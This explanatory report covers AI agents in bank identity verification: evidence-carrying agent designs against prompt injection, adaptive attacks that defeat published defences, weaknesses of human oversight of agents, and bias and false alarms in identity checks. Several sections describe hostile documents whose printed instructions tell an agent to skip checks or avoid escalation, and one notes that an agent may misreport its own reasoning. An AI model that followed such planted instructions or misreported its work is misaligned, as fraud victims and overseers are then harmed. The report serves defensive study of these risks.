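In a design called evidence-carrying agents, the model may propose an action, but nothing it writes counts as evidence. Each action has a list of conditions. Separate programs, such as OCR software and tools that read a web page's structure, issue a certificate for each condition they can confirm, recording the value, its source and how far to trust that source. Fixed code then allows the action only if acceptable certificates cover every condition. For example, a bank could let an agent mark a passport as verified only if the issuer has confirmed the passport number and the face matcher's score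 is above the threshold.

The researchers bound the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action approved:

P ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ εₚ

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary condition, δ_impl is the chance of a bug that bypasses the check, and each εₚ is the chance that a program wrongly certifies condition *p*. A bank can use the formula to see which errors to measure, but it doesn't make any of them small.

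In one test, the complete system blocked all 140 unsafe actions, and all 60 harmless tasks succeeded. In a live browser, it blocked all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones, referring the other five to the user. A much larger test of 7,488 tasks had no failures, but it assumed that every certificate was correct, so it tested only the final piece of code. Asking a second model to judge the actions worked far worse. In a comparison on 500 tasks, GPT-5.4 as the judge approved 99 percent of the unsafe actions.

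Zhang and colleagues also attacked the certifying programs directly. At first, 15 percent of 1,500 attempts got past the whole system. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, but the fixes targeted these same kinds of attack, so the result is only weak evidence that the system would stop new kinds.

The protection disappears if the attacker controls every source of evidence. When the researchers attacked two unprotected sources together, all 100 attempts succeeded. This matters for uploaded passports because the printed text, the machine-readable lines and the portrait all come from one image supplied by the applicant. Three certificates based on that image may provide little more assurance than one. An answer from the issuer or a signed chip adds evidence that the applicant can't edit.

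### What a clean test shows

Suppose a bank submits 300 hostile documents to its agent and none succeeds. If each has the same probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials this is about 1 percent, or ten successes in 1,000 hostile documents. A fraudster with 15 independent attempts at that rate would have a 14 percent chance of at least one success. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the bank needs about 3,000 trials without a success. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 2.67 percent for their 140 unsafe actions.)

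Independent trials are hard to get. If the 300 documents are 10 hostile texts, each printed on 30 passports, and the model treats all copies of a text alike, the bank has only 10 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 26 percent.

Real attackers break the assumption more seriously, because they learn from failures and reuse whatever works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. One defence marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, a difference that more trials from the fixed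 list would not have revealed.

Newer models are harder to attack, but they aren't immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used cooperating AI agents to search for attacks on several models, including four versions of Gemini without their external safeguards. The agents could still mislead models that had looked robust on public tests, and every model was markedly easier to attack when the attacking agents were more capable.

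The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which is better evidence than the same result from a fixed list because the attacker adapted throughout. But each attempt depended on the ones before it, so 3/n isn't a valid limit here either. A bank can learn more from an adaptive test by recording how many attempts the attacker needed and whether the success rate was still rising when the test ended.

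Nearly all the experiments described here count leaked data or unauthorised actions, and a design can score zero on both while approving forged passports. To measure that, the bank has to ask its testers to try to get a false applicant accepted.

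## Does human review still catch what the agent misses?

Human reviewers catch some of what an agent misses, but less than most people would expect. They are often poor at comparing strangers' faces, an algorithm's verdict sways their judgement, and they can't examine cases that never reach them. Banks can't drop human review, because EU law will require meaningful human intervention in these decisions from July 2027. How much fraud human review stops depends largely on how the bank organises it.

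### Matching faces for a living

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 passport officers at their own desks in Sydney on a normal working day. Students brought numbered cards to the desks. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop showed a photo for ten seconds, either of that student or of a similar-looking one. The officers accepted 14 percent of the false photos and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones.

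The test was easier than the real job in some ways. The genuine photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a small and varied group of students.

Two years later, the researchers ran a test closer to the work of a bank's remote reviewer, who compares two pictures. In it, 27 officers and 38 new students compared recent photos with two-year-old photos or official ID photos. The two groups together correctly identified 71 percent of the genuine pairs and 89 percent of the mismatched ones. The officers took much longer than the students but were slightly more accurate in only one of the four conditions. Thirty officers also averaged 79 percent on a standard face-matching test, against 81 percent for the general population, a difference that was not statistically significant.

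Length of service made no difference in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn from their errors.

Bank employees seem to be no better than students at matching faces. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students the same 30 pairs of faces to compare, with no time limit. The groups performed about equally well, and neither years of experience nor the number of identities a person checked each week predicted accuracy.

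Individuals differ far more than these groups do. Some of the Sydney officers made no errors, while others scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would score 50. Nearly all of them had already taken a short course, so a bank would probably gain more by testing job candidates than by giving everyone such a course. It would gain little by asking an average analyst to repeat a good face matcher's comparison of clear photos, because the best matchers are much more accurate than the average person.

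### When almost every applicant is honest

Face-matching tests often use mismatched faces in half of the pairs, but few bank applicants are impostors. In a 2014 study by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed 45 percent of mismatches when mismatches were rare, according to Papesh's Scientific American article *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*. When half of the pairs were mismatches, they missed 20 percent according to *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, or 25 percent according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Letting people look again at some of the pairs didn't solve the problem.

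People who rarely see a mismatch seem to need stronger evidence before they report one. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found the same pattern among people who check identity documents for a living, including bouncers, police officers and border agents. In three experiments, the largest with 1,462 participants, these professionals missed rare impostors much as everyone else did.

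Other studies have not found that people become less accurate when mismatches are rare. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 78 people sets of 40 pairs of faces in which 50, 10 or 5 percent were mismatches, along with an AI model's verdict on each pair. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the sets, but this was a weak test because the 5 percent set contained only two mismatches. Participants did become more inclined to answer "same person" when mismatches were rare.

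Feedback may explain the disagreement. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, whereas their own study and two earlier ones that found no effect did not. *How one block of trials influences the next* supports this explanation with a different task. Volunteers judging images of skin lesions became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. A KYC analyst seldom gets immediate feedback, so the 45 percent figure may overstate the problem in a bank. But analysts also know from years of experience that most applicants are honest, and no laboratory test lasts long enough to reproduce that experience.

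### An algorithm's verdict shifts the answer

Reviewers usually see a case after software has judged it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how much an earlier decision affects people's own judgments. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 for failing a control question. The volunteers compared 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" next to each pair and believed this was an earlier decision by a computer or a human.

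| Label shown with the pair | Genuine pairs judged "same" | Impostor pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The researchers then separated how well people could tell the faces apart from how readily they answered "same". Let *H* be the share of genuine pairs judged "same" and *F* the share of impostor pairs judged "same". The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then

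d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that a person needs less resemblance to answer "same". With "same person" labels, *d′* was 1.24 and *c* was 0.05, compared with 1.38 and 0.27 with "different people" labels. Only the difference in *c* exceeded the margin of error. The labels apparently changed how much resemblance the volunteers required without changing how much attention they paid to the faces, so telling reviewers to look more carefully may not help much.

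Labels from humans and computers had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than distrusted a computer's. A bank that shows a second analyst the first analyst's verdict should therefore expect the same bias.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people gave their own answer before they saw the software's. The simulated system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and participants knew this. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below what they would have scored by always agreeing with it. On pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer. When participants had marked their first answer as a guess, they switched to the system's wrong answer in a third of these trials,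 compared with 7 percent when they had been certain.

People don't always defer to algorithms. Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no errors on their 160 pairs and told participants that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate on earlier pairs. Every participant still overruled it at least once, so none scored 100 percent. Reviewers can fail to correct a system's mistakes, and they can also make a good system worse by rejecting its correct answers.

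How the software presents its result makes some difference. Mueller and colleagues found that a bare verdict of "match" or "mismatch" biased people towards "match", and that a similarity score biased them less. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the verdict raised accuracy by about 1 percent overall but didn't help when the verdict was wrong. A bank might as well show the score, but it shouldn't expect this to make its analysts good at catching the software's errors.

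Reviewing the results is harder still when the software searches a gallery for known fraudsters or repeat applicants. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 follow-up by White and others, tested people on lists of possible matches that commercial software had picked from real passport photos. Participants made errors on about half of the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students.

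### Faces that no camera took

A reviewer may also have to judge whether a face is real. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people 80 real faces and 80 faces made by the image generator StyleGAN3. Typical participants recognised about 30 percent of the artificial faces. They did worse than guessing because they were more likely to accept an artificial face as real than a genuine one. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41 percent, which was no better than guessing once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

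A five-minute lesson about common flaws in artificial faces, such as a misplaced tooth or an odd hairline, raised the detection rate to 64 percent for super-recognisers and 51 percent for typical participants. The second figure overstates the benefit, because typical participants also became more likely to call real faces artificial and overall still couldn't tell the two apart. The lesson also depends on flaws that newer generators may not leave.

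People are usually very good at recognising familiar faces, but familiarity may not help them spot fakes. According to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers couldn't distinguish ChatGPT-made pictures of celebrities from real ones, even though the researchers kept the images large and didn't allow phones. Few comparable studies appear to have tested people on AI-made identity documents. A reviewer who sees only a flat image of a document lacks most of the physical evidence, so there is little reason to expect much better results.

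### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent gives its reviewer a score, a summary, a recommendation and sometimes a record of its steps. Many organisations already depend on people to judge this output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and bodily signals as well as their answers. Participants often missed the hidden defects but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

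Showing reviewers the agent's steps doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. In the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's steps with summaries in between missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A bank that judged such a display by its analysts' speed and satisfaction would probably conclude that it works, even though it may not make their reviews more accurate.

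None of these experiments tested KYC analysts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight more broadly for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. An analyst with years of casework may know better than a volunteer which details matter. But a forged passport that an agent has summarised as "verified" is much like a hidden defect in working code, because nothing about the result looks wrong.

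### What a useful review needs

Human reviewers can catch an agent's mistake only if the case reaches them. In many designs the agent decides which cases to escalate, so a hostile document that misleads it about a passport can also stop it from sending the case to a reviewer. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it chooses which cases to escalate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed people to review 29.6 percent of its cases and the other 39.2 percent. A bank can depend less on the agent's choice if ordinary software runs cross-checks and sends any case with a mismatch to a person.

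The reviewer must also see the original evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors. If an altered image makes a model misread a passport's expiry date, a person who looks at the passport will normally read the correct date. If a document contains printed instructions for the agent to skip a search, a person who notices them will find them suspicious and won't follow them. A person who reads only the agent's summary sees neither the passport nor the printed instructions.

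Opening the image isn't enough if the analyst then makes only a generic check. The review screen could have the analyst type the birth date from the passport before it shows the agent's reading. This would provide a separate reading to compare with the agent's, which a "looks correct" button doesn't. The comparison would probably catch misread fields but not a consistent forgery.

Finally, the reviewer needs the time and authority to disagree. Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and found that people followed the software more when they had less time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the software made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Reviewing a company file takes far longer than comparing two faces, because the analyst may have to read a shareholders' agreement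 or call a registry.

An analyst's authority to overrule the agent depends on daily practice as well as the job description. If analysts must write a page to overrule the agent but can agree with one click, they will agree more often than the evidence justifies. Targets for cases per hour have a similar effect. A bank can check for this by comparing how often each analyst overrules the agent and how often those decisions turn out to be right. A very low overrule rate could mean that the agent is rarely wrong or that nobody is really reviewing its work.

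### Following 100 frauds through the review

In an invented example, a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent. Its agent flags 80 of the frauds and 495 honest applications, and opens accounts for the rest without human review. Reviewers examine the 575 flagged cases and reject 56 of the frauds and about 50 honest applicants. Then fraudsters start using hostile inputs that halve the number of frauds the agent flags. The reviewers still catch 70 percent of the frauds they see.

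| | Before | With hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds the agent flags | 80 | 40 |
| Honest applications it flags | 495 | 495 |
| Frauds the reviewers reject | 56 | 28 |
| Frauds the reviewers clear | 24 | 12 |
| Frauds that never reach a reviewer | 20 | 60 |
| Total frauds that pass | 44 | 72 |

The number of frauds that pass rises by almost two-thirds, although the reviewers work as well as before. Even with perfect reviewers, 60 would still pass, because the reviewers never see those cases.

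The bank might not notice, because the review queue shrinks by only 7 percent, from 575 cases to 535. Total rejections fall more sharply, from about 106 to 78, but a manager could reasonably take this as a sign that fewer fraudsters are applying. Reviewers may also catch less than the assumed 70 percent of the frauds in their queue, because the share of frauds there falls from 14 to 7.5 percent, and people may miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rarer.

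Suppose the bank also reviews a random 2 percent of the unflagged cases, or about 190 applications. On average this sample contains 0.4 frauds before the hostile inputs and 1.2 afterwards. If *k* frauds are among the unflagged cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one is approximately

1 − 0.98ᵏ

The chance that the sample contains at least one fraud is 33 percent with the original 20 frauds and 70 percent with 60. One sample is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent has become worse, and the reviewer still has to recognise any fraud it contains. Over ten such batches, the samples would be expected to contain 4 frauds in total at the original rate and 12 at the higher one. That difference is clearer, but by then several hundred extra frauds may have passed.

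### What people add

Human reviewers do much more than compare faces, so poor results on face matching are not a sufficient argument against human review. Howard and colleagues support keeping people involved because people can recognise when automated matching isn't appropriate and can handle the cases in which it fails. If an operation has changed an applicant's face, every automatic comparison may fail, but an analyst can ask for a different document or arrange a video call.

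An analyst may also know things that are not in the file. Someone who has worked in shipping might notice that a company's stated route makes no commercial sense. Current models also know a great deal about shipping, but the analyst can phone the port, ask a colleague who handled a related customer, or remember a similar case from a previous job. This knowledge is most useful for checking company files and sources of funds, where no single image settles the question.

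Appeals also need human reviewers, because the same agent given the same file will probably repeat its mistake. An honest applicant who has been refused can explain to a person what the check got wrong, and that person can look for evidence that the original process didn't consider.

People are also better placed to spot new patterns. Software can search thousands of uploads for the same carpet in the background, but usually only after someone has realised that it matters. The deepfake fraud at ABN AMRO came to light through a single mismatched application. Agents can already help investigate after such a discovery, and they may come to spot more of these patterns themselves. For now, FATF's advice to train staff better remains sensible.

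There is a strong case for having an accountable human reviewer even when they miss a fraud, because their records can help convict the culprits and their liability can help compensate the victim. Papesh describes a notary who failed to spot that the man in front of him was impersonating Clifford Lambert, an art dealer whom the impostor's associates had murdered. The fraudsters used the notarised papers to take about $200,000 from Lambert's accounts. But the notary had recorded the impostor's fingerprint in his journal, and it eventually led to the conviction of six people. Lambert's estate also received $10,000 from the notary's insurance.

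### Blind review, sampling and planted cases

In a blind second review, the reviewer judges the original evidence without knowing what the agent or another reviewer decided. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* supports this approach. They found that people generally did better on face pairs that the computer had left unresolved than on pairs it had labelled wrongly, which suggests that it is harder to overrule a wrong answer than to find the right one without help.

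Suppose two people in the invented example separately examine every flagged case, and the bank refuses an applicant if either objects. If their errors are unrelated, they clear about 7 of the 80 flagged frauds instead of 24, so the total number of frauds that pass falls from 44 to about 27. The number of honest applicants the bank rejects rises from 50 to about 94, and the review takes twice the work. The bank could instead send disagreements to a third person, which would spare some of the honest applicants but let more frauds through.

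The real gain would probably be smaller, because good lookalikes are hard for every reviewer to detect, and often for the software too. Mueller and colleagues found that people's ratings of how similar two faces looked correlated moderately with the algorithm's scores. Blinding prevents one judgement from influencing another, but it doesn't make a difficult pair easier to judge. A second review of flagged cases also misses any fraud the agent didn't flag.

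The bank can find frauds that the agent didn't flag by sampling unflagged cases that have some other warning sign, such as a device that several applicants have used or a payment pattern that doesn't fit the stated business. If fraud were ten times as common in these cases as among unflagged applications generally, a targeted sample of 190 would contain about 12 frauds during the attack, compared with 1.2 in a random sample of the same size.

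The warning signs used to select cases for review must come from outside the agent, since hostile inputs could have influenced any risk score it gives. Targeted review also finds mainly the kinds of fraud the bank already suspects. A small random sample is therefore still worthwhile, both to estimate how much the agent misses and to give reviewers a chance of finding something nobody thought to look for. Reviewers of either sample should work blind, without knowing that the agent has already passed every case they see.

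Planted test cases give the quickest measurement because the bank already knows the documents are false. It submits them through the normal upload route and counts how many get past both the agent and the reviewers. Of 100 false documents, the process in the example would stop about 56 before the attack and 28 afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance. But this works only if the planted documents include the kind of hostile input that the fraudsters use. If they are all ordinary forgeries, the agent may flag 80 of them as usual, and the bank will conclude that nothing has changed.

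Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, an analysis of many studies of visual search, describes experiments in which people searched for rare targets. A short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made them more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted after targets became rare again. But according to Weatherford and colleagues, similar bursts, extra time and warnings about errors have all failed to stop people from accepting rare false IDs when matching faces, and in one of their earlier studies feedback made the problem worse. Planted cases are therefore more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

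The test set should also include genuine documents that are worn, are badly lit or have an old portrait. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that the bank plants forgeries can get a perfect score by rejecting everything doubtful.

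## What do stricter checks cost honest applicants?

A bank that turns down every doubtful application will stop more fraud, but it will also refuse honest people, especially those with a worn or unfamiliar document, a poor camera, or a name that differs between records. US government tests have measured some of these effects and found large differences between products and smaller ones between groups of people. The tests cover faces and American identity cards much better than unusual documents.

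### Who fails

Wear removes the fine detail that a document classifier relies on, and a classifier trained on few examples of a foreign document may flag that document's normal features as suspicious. Biometric Update reported that even with American documents, four of the seven checks in the Homeland Security trials rejected too many genuine ones.

Someone who has recently married may have one name on the application form and another on the passport. Software that compares the two will rightly report a mismatch, because a stolen document would produce the same result. People whose names can be spelled several ways in Latin letters have this problem repeatedly.

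The published error rates don't include people without standard identity documents, such as some asylum seekers, because the tests use only volunteers who have them.

Raising a threshold can also widen an existing gap between groups' refusal rates. Suppose the scores of honest applicants follow bell curves of equal width in two groups, and the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations below the first group's average but only 2 below the second's. The bank refuses 0.6 percent of honest applicants in the first group and 2.3 percent in the second. If it raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, it refuses 2.3 and 6.7 percent, so the gap grows from 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

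### The GSA study

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, the sign-on service for US government websites. The agency's earlier tests found that major face matching products had "disproportionately high" false rejection rates for African Americans, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*. The GSA then ran a much larger study with university researchers.

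*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used their own phone, wherever they were, to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, once for each of five commercial products. The researchers gave the products animal names.

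| Product | Honest people rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

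The researchers set the margin by redrawing their sample at random 1,000 times and recording how far chance alone moved any group's rate. They counted a difference as statistically clear only if a group's rate differed from the product's average by more than this margin. No product showed a statistically clear difference by age or sex.

That is weaker than a finding of equal treatment. A group that Marmot rejected 14.9 percent of the time would still fall inside the margin, although its members would fail about 40 percent more often than the average participant. Three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for the group with the darkest skin tones, so Dingo may not be the only product with this problem. The study was too small to settle that, with only 576 people in that group.

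The overall rates matter at least as much as the differences. Marmot rejected one honest person in ten. At that rate, the bank in the earlier example would refuse about 1,040 of its 9,900 honest applicants instead of 198. One reason the rate is higher is that the study tested the whole process, while the Homeland Security trials tested each step separately. If a document check rejects 3.15 percent of honest people, a liveness check 4.8 percent and a face matcher 1 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the three checks together reject 8.7 percent. The first two figures come from products that met every threshold in those trials.

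Real applicants can usually try again, which the volunteers could not. But a second attempt helps least when a worn card or an old camera made the first one fail, because the problem is still there. Limits on the number of attempts also affect these applicants.

The true rates could also be higher than those in the table, which leaves out everyone who gave up partway. The results don't cover fraud detection, so Marmot may have rejected fewer honest people partly because it was more lenient.

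The study doesn't show which step caused the rejections. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA promised to analyze that question and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. Nextgov/FCW reported in *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) that a final report was due in 2025, but none seems to have appeared.

### Age, phones and blindness

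The newer Homeland Security trials found that face matching worked fairly evenly across groups. Biometric Update reported that a couple of the 16 products failed to extract the portrait from the document more often for some groups, but most had low failure rates for everyone.

Age matters more in active liveness checks than in passive ones. The vendor Paravision reports that some active systems in the 2025 trials made more errors with older users. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that in an earlier round of 21 liveness products, most of the six active ones rejected older people significantly more often. Both accounts come from companies promoting passive products, and neither gives the size of the difference. But the effect is plausible, since an active check also tests how quickly a person understands and follows instructions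 on a screen.

The rate at which honest users are rejected can depend heavily on their phone. In the liveness study by Howard and colleagues, when an app took the selfie automatically, one product rejected 5 percent of honest users on an iPhone 14, 14 percent on a Google Pixel 7 and 21 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another product rejected 9 percent on the iPhone and almost nobody on the other two. A bank has to test its own product on many phone models, because recommending one brand wouldn't fix the problem.

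All three phones came out in 2022, and the 2025 face matching trial used the same three, according to Mobile ID World. Neither test shows how someone with a cheap or eight-year-old phone would do.

Certification doesn't necessarily close these gaps. *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, publishes for product testing, makes it optional to evaluate differences between demographic groups.

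Blind people have trouble with identity checks even before an algorithm evaluates them. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) describes interviews with 16 blind or nearly blind people about identity checks for US government services. They described screens that didn't work for them, reliance on other people, and repeated verification. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they show a burden that rejection rates leave out. Someone who passes only with a neighbour's help counts as a success, even though the neighbour has seen their documents.

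### Innocent text that a filter takes for an attack

Checks run by AI agents can fail honest applicants in a way that older checks couldn't. Many developers put a detector in front of the agent, usually a small model that blocks any incoming text resembling a prompt injection. Honest documents can trigger it, especially company papers, because contracts are full of commands. For example, a shareholders' agreement may override an earlier agreement or require the directors to ignore a clause.

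Nobody appears to have measured how often stricter checks wrongly flag honest applicants' identity documents or KYC files. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of text, and the results vary widely.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 attack detectors on the results returned by an agent's tools, such as bank records and calendar entries. Liu replayed the correct steps of 772 simulated tasks with no attack present, so every alarm was false. Some detectors flagged nothing, while one flagged more than 90 percent of the results in one of the two sets of tasks. One detector classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. Another flagged 30 percent of the results in the smaller set and would have stopped 69 percent of the tasks in that set, because a single alarm is enough to block a task.

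That second detector flagged only about 1 percent of ordinary emails, so a bank that tested it only on prose would not have seen its false alarms on other kinds of text. OCR output from a passport looks more like a database record than an email, and Liu found that format alone can change the result. For one detector, correctly labelling the source of the text cut the false alarm rate from 86 percent to 4 percent in one set of tasks.

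A detector can catch many attacks while raising few false alarms. The one that caught the most attacks in both sets of tasks raised false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless results, though it was tested only on fixed attacks.

Filters sometimes wrongly flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test set of 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three such words. When *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used this kind of test on newer filters, one wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the sentences with one such word and 10.6 percent of those with three, while another flagged none.

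In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector that did extremely well on standard test data blocked about a third of the harmless texts that touched on security. They chose those texts to provoke mistakes, so the figure is not an estimate of everyday performance. Extra training on harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on texts resembling those examples but left most of the errors on texts from public sources. A simpler detector, based on word frequencies, flagged 25 percent of harmless legal texts, which suggests that honest applicants could be flagged for submitting documents such as shareholders' agreements.

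If a bank trains the agent's own model to resist injections instead of using a detector, the agent can still block harmless text. In a small test, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that one such method made a model refuse about 70 percent of 61 harmless texts, including ordinary software instructions containing the word "override".

Large models used as detectors do better, but their errors add up over many pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 3.8 to 4.8 percent of harmless web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the lowest rate among the leading models tested. Suppose an agent reads 20 pages about each applicant during adverse media screening and has a 4 percent chance of a false alarm on each page. If the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm for about 56 percent of honest applicants.

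Job application screening is the closest case to onboarding. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports no false alarms on clean résumés, but it tested only 32, all of them synthetic. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent. The detector also treats invisible formatting characters as a warning sign, and ordinary Persian text uses one of them to control how letters join. A filter like this could therefore treat people differently by language, even though it doesn't analyze faces.

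A false alarm of this kind is worse for the applicant than a blurry photo, because it looks like evidence of dishonesty. The bank may report its suspicion and would then have to keep the report secret from the applicant. Barach's design can hold a flagged document for a person to examine, which seems the right default for banks too. The reviewer should see the exact words that caused the alarm, since a harmless contract clause is usually easy to recognise.

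### Proportion, and the people whom fraud hurts

FATF issued guidance on financial inclusion in 2025 after changing its first recommendation to put more weight on checks that are proportionate to the risk. It has also revised its assessors' methodology to match, but none of this requires a bank to accept a particular customer. Speaking of people shut out of banking by cost or missing paperwork, FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said, "In the majority of cases, these people are not higher risk." She also argued that excluding people enlarges the cash economy in which criminals hide.

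The duty to honest applicants conflicts with the duty to people who never applied. A stricter check would have protected the people whose names were on the 47 fraudulent accounts at ABN AMRO, who were as honest as any rejected applicant.

Neither duty determines how strict the checks should be. Suppose the bank in the example adopts a stricter setting that raises the false rejection rate by one percentage point and lowers the false acceptance rate by ten points. It refuses 99 more honest people and stops 10 more frauds. Total harm falls only if the average fraud does more than about ten times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal. An account that launders money for a violent gang easily exceeds that ratio. For a refused applicant, the harm could be a trip to a branch or the loss of a job that pays wages only by bank transfer.

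Banks probably have an incentive to refuse too many people. A bank may have to cover fraud losses, and supervisors fined Monzo and ABN AMRO for checks that were too lax, but the business a bank loses by wrongly refusing a customer mostly doesn't appear in its accounts.

### What the applicant hands over

Stricter checks usually collect more data, such as a video instead of a photo, a second document, or a new selfie after each failed attempt. Honest applicants therefore often give up more privacy if they fail the first attempt than if they pass it. If images of their faces leak, they can't change their faces as they could a leaked password.

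Some defences against fraud depend on keeping this data. A bank can't recognise a face from an earlier application unless it has stored the faces of its applicants, nearly all of whom are honest. Fatima and colleagues required vendors to delete each volunteer's data within 24 hours. An EU bank can't delete data that quickly because of its record-keeping duties, though a vendor that only performs the check may be able to delete its own copies.

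Measuring unfairness also requires personal data. According to GSA, its volunteers gave their race, ethnicity, income and education, as well as a selfie, a photo of their identity document and their Social Security number. To find out whether its check rejects darker-skinned customers more often than others, a bank needs similar information, which many customers would rather not give. Testing with paid volunteers is a reasonable compromise because the bank doesn't have to record every applicant's race.

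Frequent checks may also help fraudsters indirectly. A request like the one in the Amsterdam flat advert sounds normal because so many legitimate firms make it.

### Another route, a reason and a person

An alternative route helps most when the ordinary check can't work at all. In Sweden, the bankers' association and the migration agency set up an online process that lets the agency confirm an asylum seeker's identity to the bank. The bank gets evidence from an independent source, so the route isn't just a weaker version of the normal check.

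Among the alternatives, Fatima and colleagues note that enrolling in person is less convenient and that relying only on a name, birth date and Social Security number is more open to fraud. They suggest checking a driving licence against the issuer's records where possible. This could help an applicant with a worn card, but not one whose phone takes poor selfies.

A bank can also reduce what is at stake by offering a restricted account. Singapore's monetary authority works with banks to provide such accounts to higher-risk customers, including some who have served sentences for serious financial crimes. The accounts meet basic needs and are monitored more closely. Banks there must document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject someone or close an account. A similar account could suit an honest applicant whose papers are incomplete, provided the bank has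 established who they are.

Telling applicants why they were rejected takes little effort and helps those who can fix the problem by retaking a photo or sending a marriage certificate. It can also help a forger. A bank can reasonably tell everyone that an image was too dark or a document had expired, without revealing which printing detail looked wrong.

The reason given for a refusal also has to be true. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), an analysis of agents in regulated finance, points out that a manipulated value can change a KYC decision without anyone noticing. If the decision falls under US credit law, the notice to the applicant may state a reason that did not cause the refusal. The same could happen if the agent gives a mistaken account of its own reasoning. Taking the stated reason from the software rule that stopped the case is safer than having the agent write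 one.

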